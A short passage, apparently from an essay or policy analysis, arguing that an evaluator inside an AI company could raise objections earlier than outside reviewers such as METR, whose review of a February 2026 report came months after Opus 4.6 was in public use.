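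The main advantage of an evaluator inside the company would be that she could raise objections earlier. METR published its review of the February 2026 report in May, after Opus 4.6 had been in public use for months. The current policy gives outside reviewers 30 days to comment, but it does not require the company to wait for their comments before using a model. An inside evaluator could question a survey before staff filled it in, and object to a model before the company used it to work on its successor.
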